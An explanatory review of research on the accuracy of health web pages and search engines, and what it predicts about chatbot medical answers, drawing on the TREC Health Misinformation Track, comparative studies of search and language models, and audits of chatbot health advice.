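# What research on health search quality predicts about chatbot medical answers

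## How search engines and chatbots turn web pages into a health answer

For more than two decades, researchers have studied whether the web pages that search engines return for medical questions are correct, who publishes them, and which ones come first. Chatbots, which use a large language model to write answers in sentences, now answer many of the same questions, and their models learn from much of the same web. Mendel, Singh and colleagues, in *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, surveyed 2,002 US adults in February 2024. Of these, 1,913 had looked up health questions with a search engine and 642 with a language model. The older research could therefore predict where chatbots' medical answers go wrong, if the faults of web pages carry over into those answers. Some may not, because search engines and chatbots process pages very differently.

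One example is the question "Does evening primrose oil help eczema?" The oil contains gamma-linolenic acid (GLA), a fatty acid that some people believed would calm inflamed skin. The medical consensus is that it does not help. Cochrane's *Oral evening primrose oil and borage oil for eczema*, a 2013 review of clinical trials, covered 27 studies with 1,596 participants, and 19 of the studies tested evening primrose oil. In the seven trials whose results the reviewers could pool, symptom ratings from patients taking the oil and patients taking a placebo differed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, which is well within chance. The reviewers thought further trials would be hard to justify. *Evening Primrose Oil*, a fact sheet from the US government's National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH), gives the same answer and mentions that oil supplements are promoted for eczema.

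Other web pages give a less clear picture. According to Testing Treatments' *Evening primrose oil for eczema*, studies sponsored by supplement makers heavily influenced the published evidence. In 1995 the UK Department of Health asked independent researchers to review 20 studies, published and unpublished. They found no benefit, and the department kept the report private because the manufacturers objected. The National Eczema Association, a patient charity, explains in *Get the Facts* how GLA might lower inflammation and describes growing interest in the oil. A web crawler can collect all of these pages.

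### The search engine's route

Google describes its search engine as three stages: crawling, indexing and serving. Crawlers are automated programs that download pages, which they find mainly by following links from pages already crawled. They miss pages that site owners block or that sit behind a login. In indexing, Google's software analyses a page's text, titles and images, groups it with pages of similar content, and picks one page to represent the group. The same product description for evening primrose oil pasted into fifty shop sites should therefore count roughly once, while fifty articles that repeat its claim in different words would probably count separately.

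In the serving step, the software finds pages in the index that match the query and ranks them by hundreds of factors, which can include the searcher's location, language and device. Google does not accept payment for a higher rank. The searcher then sees a results page with a ranked list of links, snippets and panels. It may show the Cochrane review, the charity's page and a supplement shop together, each under its own name.

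Search engine users make the final decision themselves, and *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) models two ways they might do it. A "lazy" reader believes the first page in the list that gives a clear yes or no. A "diligent" reader continues until three pages have given an answer, then accepts the majority view. Across four search engines, the lazy reader had to inspect between 1.4 and 2 results on average, and the diligent reader between 4.3 and 5.5. If the first page wrongly supports a treatment and the next two correctly reject it, the lazy reader gets the wrong answer and the diligent reader gets the right one.

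### The chatbot's route

A chatbot also starts with crawled web pages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources: publicly available internet text, material from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. Open projects publish more detail. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that most of the pretraining corpus, the text its models first learned from, came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

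Developers then throw away most of the web pages they collect. The Olmo 3 team first dropped pages whose addresses contained banned words, about 1% of the pool. That step and other rules of thumb about the form of the text removed 76% of the pool in all, and a test for English removed another 2.5%. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) recounts that the developers of the earlier OLMo 2 took their web pages from a ready-made collection called DCLM-Baseline. Its makers had started with pages that had already passed such rules, scored them with a small text classifier and kept the top 10%. OpenAI gives less detail about its own practice. Its *Privacy designed with intelligence* mentions excluding sites known for spam, illegal content or harmful material, then removing duplicates. These are all quality filters, meaning rules or classifiers that decide which documents enter the corpus. None of them, as described,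 compares a page's claims with medical evidence, so there is no obvious reason they would remove a fluent, well-spelled article on the benefits of GLA.

In pretraining, software adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that it predicts the next word in this text a little better. Sentences about evening primrose oil and eczema push the weights towards "may help" or "no better than placebo", depending on how often each phrase appears in the corpus and in what context. What the weights retain is not linked to an address, author or date. Post-training follows, and for Meta's Llama 3, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues describe several rounds in which the model is trained to imitate example answers and then adjusted towards answers that people prefer. This stage mostly shapes manner, such as how readily a chatbot hedges or sends someone to a doctor, but it can also change the substance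 of an answer.

Many chatbots retrieve documents to help answer a question. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) describe the basic design in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. A retriever ranks documents for the question, and the model receives the question and the top few documents before writing its answer. Often the retriever selects passages rather than whole pages. In one of their experiments, they cut documents into overlapping 512-word passages, ranked them, and gave the model the top ten. The model can therefore receive a page's enthusiastic opening without the warning in its last paragraph.

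Search engines and chatbots have the most in common in how they retrieve pages. Google tells website owners that AI Overviews and AI Mode, the parts of its search service that write answers, fetch pages from the ordinary search index through the core ranking systems. A page that is not eligible for ordinary search cannot appear in them. Google therefore says that search engine optimisation, which means writing and arranging pages so that they rank higher, still works. In a new step, which Google calls query fan-out, the model turns the user's question into several related queries and runs them at once. In Google's own example, a question about fixing a weedy lawn produces the query "best herbicides for lawns", which limits the search to herbicides. If the eczema question were expanded in a similar way, to something like "best evening primrose oil for eczema", the search would bring in pages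 from people who sell the oil.

When Fernández-Pichel and colleagues put the eczema question to GPT-4, an OpenAI model whose training text ended in September 2021, the reply began "Some research suggests that it may help in reducing symptoms". They classed this as contradicting the medical consensus, and the question was one of the few that all seven of their models got wrong. The sentence is defensible if taken literally, since some research did suggest that, but it lumps the old sponsored studies together with the later reviews and barely reflects what the reviews found. Readers of a results page can at least see that a shop and a government agency disagree, while this sentence gives them no conflicting sources to compare.

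### How researchers score quality

Much of the older literature on health websites relies on checklists. DISCERN, a tool for written information about treatment choices, has 16 items, each scored from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 80. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) benchmarks give one point each for naming the author, citing sources, disclosing interests and dating the page. Both measure how a text reports its claims more than whether the claims are true. A supplement seller who meets all four JAMA criteria gets full marks even if the oil they recommend for eczema doesn't work.

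The checklists give odd results when applied to chatbots. Srinivasan, Baskaran and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information*, scored 75 websites on type 2 diabetes and four patient leaflets, one each from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The average DISCERN scores were similar, at 42.6 for the websites and 43.9 for the leaflets. On the JAMA benchmarks, the websites averaged 2.74 and every leaflet scored zero. The prompt had asked only for a leaflet, with no mention of sources or dates, so the zeros reflect missing labels and don't show whether the advice was sound. The scores also depended on the rater. The three human raters agreed closely with one another, but ChatGPT gave the same websites an average of 58.5, and its scores correlated only weakly with theirs. Checklist studies that use a chatbot as the rater are therefore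 hard to compare with those that use people.

The alternative is to fix the right answer in advance, from medical consensus, and check each page against it. The usual summary is precision at k, the share of the first k results that give the correct answer:

P@k = (correct answers among the first k results) / k

Suppose a search for the eczema question returned these five pages.

| Rank | Page | Its answer | Correct? | P@k |
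|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient charity | Yes | No | 0/1 = 0 |
| 2 | Government fact sheet | No | Yes | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 3 | Shop listing with no health claim | None | No | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 4 | Review of trials | No | Yes | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 5 | Personal blog | Yes | No | 2/5 = 0.40 |

P@5 is 0.40, and it would stay 0.40 if the charity and the review of trials changed places, because the measure ignores order within the first k results. It also counts the shop listing, which doesn't answer the question, as a failure equal to the blog, which answers it wrongly. Without the shop listing, two of the four remaining answers are correct. A low P@k can therefore mean that many pages contain misinformation or just that many don't answer the question. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues count pages with no answer as failures in their main figures, though they also report results without them. They used software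 to pick out the relevant passages and GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to label each one as yes, no or no answer, rather than reading the pages themselves. They accept that this process makes some mistakes.

A chatbot gives one answer to each question, so the equivalent of P@k is its accuracy over a set of questions. In the main tests, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues forced the models to reply with only yes or no, so the models, unlike web pages, could not leave a question unanswered.

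### The TREC Health Misinformation Track

Their questions came from the Health Misinformation Track of TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference. TREC is a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which research groups run their search systems on the same questions and the same pages. In this track, the groups had to rank correct and credible health pages high and keep incorrect ones out. The track ran from 2019, when it was called the Decision Track, to 2022.

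In *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, Clarke, Maistro and Smucker describe how they wrote 50 questions for that year's test, each about whether a treatment works for a condition, such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?" For each question they consulted a credible source, declared the treatment helpful or unhelpful, and recorded a link to the source. Half the treatments were helpful, so a system that always answered yes would be right half the time. "Consensus" here rests on the organisers' reading of a single linked page. That is usually harmless, though the source can be odd. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, cites a page on the WD-40 brand's website as evidence that WD-40 does not treat arthritis.

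NIST's assessors then read the pages that the competing systems had ranked near the top. They judged whether each page would help a searcher answer the question, whether it supported the treatment, argued against it or stayed neutral, and how credible it was on a scale from 0 to 2. The TREC Health Misinformation Track's *TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track Assessing Guidelines* (2021) told them not to judge correctness and did not require them to know the official answer. The organisers worked out correctness afterwards, counting a page as helpful if it supported a helpful treatment or argued against an unhelpful one, and as harmful if it did the opposite. For the eczema question, a page in favour of the oil would count as harmful.

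Assessors had to call a page useful even if they believed it was false. The reasoning was that misinformation does harm when searchers mistake it for useful information. But the guidelines also list contradicting well-known medical consensus as a sign of low credibility, so the assessments still involve some judgment of truth.

The organisers combined the three judgments into a scale from 12 down to −3. Very useful, correct pages with excellent credibility score highest. Useless pages get 0, and incorrect pages score below zero. The lowest score goes to incorrect pages from the most credible sources, because readers are most likely to believe them. Precision at k has no such penalty. Clarke and colleagues then scored each system on how closely its ranking resembled an ideal list of helpful pages and, separately, an ideal list of harmful ones. An ordinary keyword ranking came slightly closer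 to the harmful list than to the helpful one. The test was small, with only 32 questions analysed, because the assessors ran out of time after 35 and three of those had no harmful pages.

The web pages that trained assessors judged one by one in 2021 came from the same crawl as a real training corpus. They were drawn from C4, a collection of web text that Google used to train a language model called T5, and which derives from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. The track used C4's "noclean" version, which has more than a billion English pages, and used it again in 2022. In 2021 the organisers avoided the clean version, which is meant for training, because the cleaning often removed section headings and other important material. A harmful page in the noclean collection may therefore have lost sentences in the cleaning, or been removed altogether, before any model trained on it.

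### What would count as carry-over

Carry-over means that a failure first measured in health search reappears in chatbot answers. To show it, a researcher must find the same kind of error on the same kind of question and be able to trace how the chatbot reached it.

Chatbots also make some errors that research on bad web pages would not have predicted, such as misreading the question. When Fernández-Pichel and colleagues asked "Can bleach prevent COVID-19?", the models they tested warned against drinking bleach, but the researchers took the question to be about disinfecting surfaces.

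It is hard to tell whether chatbots get their errors from bad web pages. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues found that search engines also did much worse on the questions that every model got wrong, and concluded that the problem lay more with the questions than with the models. Bad pages could explain this if they both filled the search results and were used to train the models. A common cause, such as thin or contested evidence, would explain it equally well. The cause is also unclear for the COVID-19 questions, which models answered well. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues tentatively credited careful selection of data on a prominent topic. Amirshahi and colleagues also found models harder to mislead about COVID-19 than about other health topics, and suspected that post-training was the reason.

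Retrieval is the easier route to trace because an experimenter can change the page and keep everything else the same, so a change in the answer can be attributed to the page. Amirshahi and colleagues gave a model the same question with a helpful page, a harmful page, a deliberately falsified page, and no page. Because they chose the pages themselves, their experiment covers only the step from page to answer. In a full system, a retriever would have to select the harmful page before it could affect the answer.

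Tracing a chatbot's error to its training text takes more than finding the false claim there, because the correction is usually there too. Researchers would have to show that the answer depends on the balance between the two, ideally by training a model on altered text and checking whether its answer changes. They can at least search the training text of open models such as Olmo, but not that of GPT-4, which OpenAI has not disclosed. GPT-4's error about evening primrose oil fits this explanation, both in the kind of error and the kind of question, but its cause remains a guess.

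## Search engines and chatbots tested on the same health questions

Carry-over should be easiest to see when search engines and language models answer the same questions. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues tested both on 150 yes-or-no questions, 50 each from the 2020, 2021 and 2022 TREC Health Misinformation Tracks. The 2020 questions are all about COVID-19. The 2021 and 2022 questions cover a range of medical topics, and the 2022 set probably has fewer specialised ones. The researchers put every question to seven language models and to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, keeping the top 20 results from each search engine. Between 50% and 70% of the search results gave the correct answer, while the models were right about 80% of the time. Much of that gap comes from pages that gave no answer.

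### Wrong pages and pages with no answer

At any given rank, 15 to 20 of the 50 questions in a set returned a page with no clear yes or no. Among the pages that did answer, 80% to 90% were correct. Wrong answers made up 10% to 15% of all results. Someone who asked all 50 questions and opened one result for each would find about 27 correct pages, 6 wrong ones and 17 that didn't answer.

Bing scored slightly higher than the others, but no difference between any two engines was statistically significant, either for the first result or for the top 20. Precision stayed roughly level down the list, which the researchers count in the engines' favour because the later results were still useful. It also means that higher-ranked pages within the top 20 were not much more likely to be correct.

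A simulated lazy reader, who stops at the first answer, did as well as or better than a simulated diligent reader, who keeps reading until finding three. The diligent reader also ran out of results more often before reaching a decision. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues conclude that the top answer is usually enough.

There may be a less comfortable explanation. Suppose that 85% of answering pages are correct and that each page's errors are independent of the others'. The majority of three pages would then be right about 94% of the time:

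0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

The diligent reader should therefore have scored about nine points higher than the lazy one, but didn't. This suggests that wrong pages cluster on certain questions. If the first page on such a question is wrong, the next two probably are too, so reading further down the list doesn't help.

Clustering would also explain why the researchers found that the simulated readers did worse than the models. These readers skip pages without an answer, and 80% to 90% of the remaining pages were correct, which is similar to the models' accuracy. But easy questions can dominate a count of pages. If one question brings up ten answering pages, all correct, and another brings up two, both wrong, then ten of the twelve pages (83%) are correct, but a reader who asks both questions gets only one right. Counting by question is fairer to both systems, and the models did better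 by that measure.

### How much the prompt changed the models' answers

Four of the seven models came from OpenAI: two versions of GPT-3, the June 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT, and GPT-4. The others were Google's Flan-T5, a small version of Meta's Llama 3, and MedLlama3, a variant of Llama 3 with extra training on medical instructions. The researchers tried three prompts. One contained only the question. Another opened with a statement that the user was a non-expert looking for medical advice online. The "expert" prompt was written in the voice of a committee of scientists and doctors who were reviewing the best research and had settled on yes or no.

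On the 2022 questions, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues recorded these accuracies:

| Model | Question only | Non-expert prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 76% | 48% | 68% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 76% | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 86% | 88% |
| Flan-T5 | 56% | 54% | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 80% | 80% |
| MedLlama3 | 78% | 76% | 80% |

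With 50 questions in a set, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so most of the gaps between models with similar scores could be due to chance. The drop for the older GPT-3 model is much too large to explain that way. Its correct answers fell from 38 to 24 when the prompt included a single sentence saying the user was not an expert. Most people who look up health questions are not experts, and few would think to write as a committee of doctors. The researchers suggest that health chatbots could add such context automatically.

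The expert prompt wasn't reliable either. On the 2021 questions, GPT-4 scored only 68% with it, and the older GPT-3 scored 36%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Some of these errors had little to do with medical knowledge. In another experiment, the researchers placed one to three solved examples before each question, on yoga for asthma, ankle braces for Achilles tendonitis, and starving a fever. With one example, accuracy on the plain question rose from 76% to 86% for the newer GPT-3 model and from 56% to 66% for Flan-T5. GPT-4 barely changed. The examples gave no facts about most of the questions, so they probably helped the weaker models use what they had already learned. Training text alone can't explain an error when the model's answer changes with the wording or an unrelated example.

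The test questions could also have been in the models' training text, since the track publishes them with their answers. The 2020 and 2021 sets came out before the training text of ChatGPT and GPT-4 ended in September 2021, and the 2022 set came out afterwards. But with the expert prompt, GPT-4 scored 20 points higher on the 2022 set than on the 2021 set, so memorised answers don't account for its results. Memorised answers might have helped Llama 3, whose training text runs to the end of 2023.

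### What happened when models read search results

The researchers also combined the two systems by giving five of the models a relevant passage from each of Google's top five results, one passage at a time, with an instruction to weigh it against the model's existing knowledge. On the COVID-19 questions, four of the five models did worse. On the other two sets, the passages generally helped, and the weakest model, the older GPT-3, gained most. Its score on the 2021 questions rose from 36% to more than 70%, about the level of much stronger models.

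That jump is too large to put down to luck, but the evidence for a general benefit is weak. Testing five models with five passages, three question sets and two prompts gave 150 comparisons with the unaided models. The researchers list seven as statistically significant, about as many as a 5% threshold would produce by chance. They call the overall results inconclusive and attribute this to the small number of questions.

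In another run, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues gave the models passages from the top three results together and grouped the questions by how many of the three gave the correct answer. The models hardly ever failed when all three were correct, but accuracy fell sharply when none were, especially on the 2020 and 2021 questions. The researchers conclude that the correctness of the passages is crucial.

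Carry-over through retrieval would produce this pattern, but the grouping also separates easy questions from hard ones. If Google's top three passages are all correct, the model would probably have answered the question correctly anyway. Passages that gave no answer also counted as not correct, so the group with no correct passages may include questions where the model received nothing useful rather than three false claims. Amirshahi and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the page.

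### Do both systems fail on the same questions?

Every model got a few of the same questions wrong. For these questions, the researchers averaged precision at 10 across the four search engines and compared it with the average for the whole question set.

| Question set | Questions that every model missed | P@10, all questions | P@10, missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
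| 2021 | 1 to 3, depending on the prompt | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 2022 | 1 or 2, depending on the prompt | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The drop is steep and appears in all three years, so it is less likely to be chance. Because of it, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues blame the questions more than the models. If they are right, we could use research on bad search results to predict where chatbots will make errors, even without knowing the cause.

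The comparison uses very few results. For 2020, two questions on four engines, with ten results each, gave 80 results, of which about five were correct. The other 75 or so may have given a wrong answer or no answer, and only wrong answers would be a shared error. The share of answering pages that were correct would distinguish the two, but the researchers report this only for whole sets.

Some of the mistakes may also come from the questions. The researchers asked the models these questions again without requiring a yes or no, read the explanations, and sorted the mistakes into three kinds. The most common was contradicting the medical consensus, as GPT-4 did on evening primrose oil. Sometimes a model misread the question, as with bleach and COVID-19. Other replies were ambiguous. Asked whether ankle braces help to heal a fracture, a model replied that they don't heal it alone but give support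 and stability and help with pain. The researchers allow that such an answer could still be useful, and a doctor might give a similar one.

With the expert prompt, fewer replies misread the question or contradicted the consensus, and more were ambiguous. These proportions come from four to seven questions, depending on the prompt, so they are a poor guide to how often each kind of error occurs in general. When seven models and nearly every web page fail to match an official answer, the question may be loosely worded or the official answer doubtful.

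The comparison also examines search results only for the questions on which the models did worst, and doesn't check how the models did on the questions with the worst search results. The models answered about 80% of questions correctly, so they must have been right on many for which the search results were poor. A better test would use all 150 questions and check whether a model's errors become more likely as the share of wrong pages rises. Until someone does this, the claim that the same questions are hard for both search engines and models is plausible but rests on a handful of cases.

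### People using Copilot or Google

In these tests, software read the search results and the models answered alone. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, Simmich and colleagues (2025) had people use the tools. They recruited 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, between November 2024 and January 2025, and randomly assigned 47 to Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web, and 50 to ordinary Google search. The participants worked through five scenarios with eight tasks, all about finding health services and benefits. In one scenario, a man who uses a wheelchair after a spinal injury wants to know whether he qualifies for a mobility allowance and which number to call for help in his own language.

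The two groups had similar average accuracy, at 68.2% for Copilot and 65.9% for Google. Copilot users did clearly better on two tasks. 84% of them named the correct service for aged care applications, compared with 58% of Google users, and they listed on average 4.67 of the six criteria for the mobility allowance, compared with 3.43. The differences on the other six tasks could have been due to chance. Google users scored higher on some of these, notably where the answer was a single contact detail or address. For example, 38 of 48 Google users gave a correct helpline number, compared with 28 of 44 Copilot users.

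The scoring probably favoured Copilot. Participants earned points for correct information and lost none for errors, so longer answers were more likely to earn points. Copilot users' answers had a median length of 158 characters, against 65 for Google users, perhaps because they could paste in the chatbot's text. Someone who listed six correct criteria and two invented ones would have received full marks. The study therefore measures whether people can find correct information with each tool, but not how much wrong information they also collect.

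Simmich and colleagues chose Copilot because it was free and needed no account, but in their own trials two months earlier, every paid tool they tested was substantially more accurate than the free ones. When a researcher pasted the scenarios into Copilot in those trials, it scored 58.2%, ten points below what participants later achieved with it. The participants may have done better because they checked the linked pages or asked follow-up questions, but Copilot may also have improved in the meantime. If the checking explains the difference, some of the accuracy that Simmich and colleagues credit to the chatbot came from its users and the pages it cited.

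Information about a service is also easier to verify than a medical claim, because people can usually confirm who is eligible on a government page. The near tie in Queensland is consistent with the models' lead on the TREC questions, but it doesn't show that the lead carries over to ordinary use. Participants were slightly less willing to adopt Copilot than Google.

### The 2026 headlines and the models behind them

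All of these models are now old. Several newspapers and websites reported new figures on chatbots' medical accuracy in 2026, but the most widely reported ones came from models of roughly the same age.

An audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues in *BMJ Open* found that half of the chatbot answers it tested on health questions were problematic. BMJ Group announced the findings in April 2026 in *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. In February 2025, the researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They judged 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and about 20% highly problematic, meaning that the answers could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Houston (2026) reported the 20% figure in the Irish Times in June, in *How accurate are AI chatbots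 when we ask them a medical question?*, and named the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

Those names cover several generations of models. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the versions as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. ChatGPT 3.5 dates from November 2022 and is older than the version Fernández-Pichel and colleagues tested.

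Tiller's team also wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which they acknowledge may overstate how often problems occur in normal use. An answer could count as problematic for treating weak claims as equal to scientific ones, even if it contained no outright falsehood. The 50% figure therefore can't be compared with the TREC error rate of about 20%.

In the audit, 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers came from open-ended questions, such as which supplements are best for overall health. A question like that invites a list, and a longer list is more likely to include something useless. The chatbots did much better on closed questions, which had a fixed answer. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues asked only closed questions in their TREC tests, so their 80% may overstate how well the models would do in ordinary conversation.

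BMJ Group also reports that 58% of Grok's answers (29 of 50) were highly problematic. This is hard to reconcile with the audit's other results, because it would leave only 20 such answers for the other four chatbots combined, and according to the same release, quality did not differ significantly among the five. The 29 probably include Grok's somewhat problematic answers as well.

Another headline figure for chatbots' accuracy was 76%. It appeared in Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT*, and ICT&health's *AI chatbots still fall short as digital doctors* repeated it in May 2026 as a finding about current systems. The figure comes from *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), which used answers collected during a week-long university competition in autumn 2024. Thirty-four participants submitted 212 answers, and nine physicians scored them, one physician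 per answer.

The average combines models that differed widely in accuracy and number of answers. The physicians rated 74% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 140 answers accurate. GPT-4o reached 85%, but on only 26 answers, and Llama 3 had three accurate answers out of six. An answer counted as accurate if it scored at least 3, meaning average, on a scale from 0 to 5. The physicians also gave about a third of all answers a harm score of 3 or more. The competition offered $1,000 for the submissions with the highest harm ratings, so some participants had a reason to look for bad answers. The study by Mingole and colleagues is useful for seeing how doctors rate answers to everyday questions, but its percentage reflects the models and participants of one week in 2024.

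The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) discussed Tiller's audit alongside a paper in *JAMA Network Open* in which testers gave 21 models realistic patient cases and asked them to "play doctor". The models also received failing grades in that paper, but working through a patient's case is a different task from checking a claim about a treatment, and search engines have no direct equivalent of it.

### How accuracy depends on the test

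A larger experiment shows how much accuracy can depend on the choice of questions. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, tested seven models, the newest of which was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025. They first used 1,975 nutrition and health claims that UK and EU regulators had authorised. In English, the models accepted about 97% of them. Every claim was true, so a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%.

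They then used 9,088 public-health claims that journalists had labelled true or false. The best models were wrong on about 28% of these and the weakest on about 44%. In the original collection, about 63% of the claims labelled true or false were true, so always answering "true" would have been wrong roughly 37% of the time, less often than the weakest model was.

The models did best on COVID-19 claims, as they did in the TREC test, and worst on general health claims and claims from scientific abstracts. Garg and Fetzer suspect that developers tuned their models specifically against COVID-19 myths. They also point out that news sites are plentiful in training text while paywalled journals are rare, and that a short statement attributed to a health agency is easier to judge than a sentence full of qualifications. All three explanations are guesses, since they did not examine any model's training.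 They also did not test the more expensive reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

### Newer models

Studies of more recent chatbots tend to be small and cover a single condition. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers injuries to a cartilage structure in the wrist. The researchers collected 11 answers each from ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. Eight of the 44 answers (18%), four from Copilot and four from Gemini, contained at least one inaccurate or misleading statement. The researchers judged none of the advice potentially harmful.

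This is encouraging compared with the older audits, though the questions were not designed to mislead. Eleven answers are also too few to tell a very accurate chatbot from a fairly accurate one, because even with no errors in eleven, the true error rate could be as high as about one in four.

None of these figures shows whether the models' lead over search has widened, because the studies didn't test a search engine on the same questions. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, also lacks a search engine comparison. It grades free-text answers against criteria written by doctors, so a rising score shows that models have improved but not how far ahead of search they are.

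Current models would very probably outscore the seven older ones on the TREC questions, but they have limited room to improve because GPT-4 already scored 86% to 88% on the 2022 set and some official answers may be disputable. Search has also changed. Simmich and colleagues asked their Google group to use a private browser window to avoid AI Overviews, and anyone running a new comparison would have to decide whether to count those as search or chatbot.

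Newer models still invent references, an error that research on web pages would not have predicted. A search engine can rank a bad page highly, but it links to pages that its crawler has found. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that 18% to 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references and 10% to 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

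Another remaining error, much more like the old problems of health search, is directing users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a November study in which six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, did this when answering common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy.

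## False health claims on the web and in training text

Estimates of how much health information on the web is false range from almost none to more than a quarter, depending on the topic and on what researchers count. What a language model learns about a treatment should depend on the balance of true and false claims about that treatment in its training text. An average over all health pages is a poor estimate of that balance.

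### How common inaccurate health pages are

By late 2001, researchers had completed at least 79 studies of health information on the web, covering 5,941 sites and 1,329 separate pages. In 55 of them (70%), they concluded that quality was a problem. They reached a positive conclusion in only seven, which tended to have weaker methods. The 70% is a share of studies, and the share of pages with errors could be much lower. Together, the studies used 86 different criteria. Accuracy, readability and design were among the most common, so a site could score badly without making a false statement.

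Results also depend on the topic. Of 47 studies on the accuracy of online nutrition information published between 1996 and 2021, about half reached unfavourable conclusions, including all four on weight loss and all three on supplements. This classification is rough because it reflects the overall tone of each study's conclusions, and two people who classified the same sample of studies agreed on only 76% of them.

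*Quality of Cancer-Related Information on New Media (2014-2023)* (Liu, 2025) pooled 75 studies of social media and chatbots, covering 297,519 posts about cancer, and estimated that 27% of posts contained misinformation. The studies' results varied far more than chance would explain and showed signs of publication bias, and only 14 of the studies had clearly set their quality criteria in advance. Social media posts also differ from the web pages that make up most of a pretraining corpus.

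*Infodemics and health misinformation*, a 2022 review of earlier reviews, includes a meta-analysis in which the share of posts with misinformation ranged from 0.2% (413 of 212,846) to 28.8% (194 of 673). Part of the gap may come from how researchers gathered the posts. A very large collection probably includes many posts that mention a disease without making any claim about it, and these lower the percentage just as pages with no answer lower precision at k.

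More recent work has found that poor quality is common even among publishers that readers might expect to trust. *Mapping the quality of Norwegian health information* (2026) covers 1,948 items of online health information on 16 topics. On average, the items met 22% of the criteria in a minimum standard, and the type of provider made hardly any difference. But the standard assesses whether the information lets people make an informed choice. Many items failed because they left out how common a problem is, or the benefits and harms of possible treatments, and an item can leave these out and still be accurate.

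We can't calculate the rate of false claims in training text from any of these figures. They suggest, however, that someone who searches hard enough will find false pages on most topics, as Clarke and colleagues did in C4.

### From repeated claims to a model's answer

A simplified case shows how a mixture of true and false pages affects a model. Suppose that a corpus contains many passages beginning "For eczema, evening primrose oil is", and that each continues with either "effective" or "useless". Let p be the share that continue with "effective", and let q be the probability that the model gives to that word. Training adjusts the weights to lower the model's average prediction error, which for these passages is

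L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The error is lowest where the slope of this curve is zero, which happens when q = p. If 30 of 100 passages call the oil effective, the model minimizes its error by giving "effective" a probability of 30%. Pretraining therefore rewards the model for reproducing the mix of claims in its training text, regardless of which claims are right. A chatbot that always chose the most likely word would call the oil useless every time, while one that picked words at random according to their probabilities would call it effective in three answers out of ten.

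The formula doesn't include the number of passages either. Once a model has seen enough text to learn the pattern, 3,000 supporting passages out of 10,000 should have the same effect as 30 out of 100.

The text around a health claim varies, and it affects how a model completes the claim. A model can learn that "effective" usually follows in text that reads like a product page, and "no better than placebo" in text that reads like a medical review. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied what models learn when their training texts contradict each other. The models learned faster from texts that were formal or had fewer spelling mistakes, and favoured the information in them. The researchers found that models favour a feature, such as formal style, when texts with that feature tend to agree with most of the data, and that changing which features go with agreement can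 create or remove a preference. A preference for formal, carefully spelled text should lead a model to favour a Cochrane review over a careless forum post, but it would do little against a well-edited article by someone who sells the remedy.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the mixture directly. They continued training four sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of language models, on passages about 52 well-established subjects, mostly general knowledge. Some passages gave the correct answer, such as Paris for the capital of France, and others gave a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille. The researchers then counted how often the models gave the false answer. Typically, 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version, so the last column below shows the estimated false share of the remaining answers, assuming that 30% matched neither.

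| False share of training passages | False share of all answers | False share of answers that took a side (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–13% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 39–47% |
| 90% or 100% | 55–64% | 79–91% |

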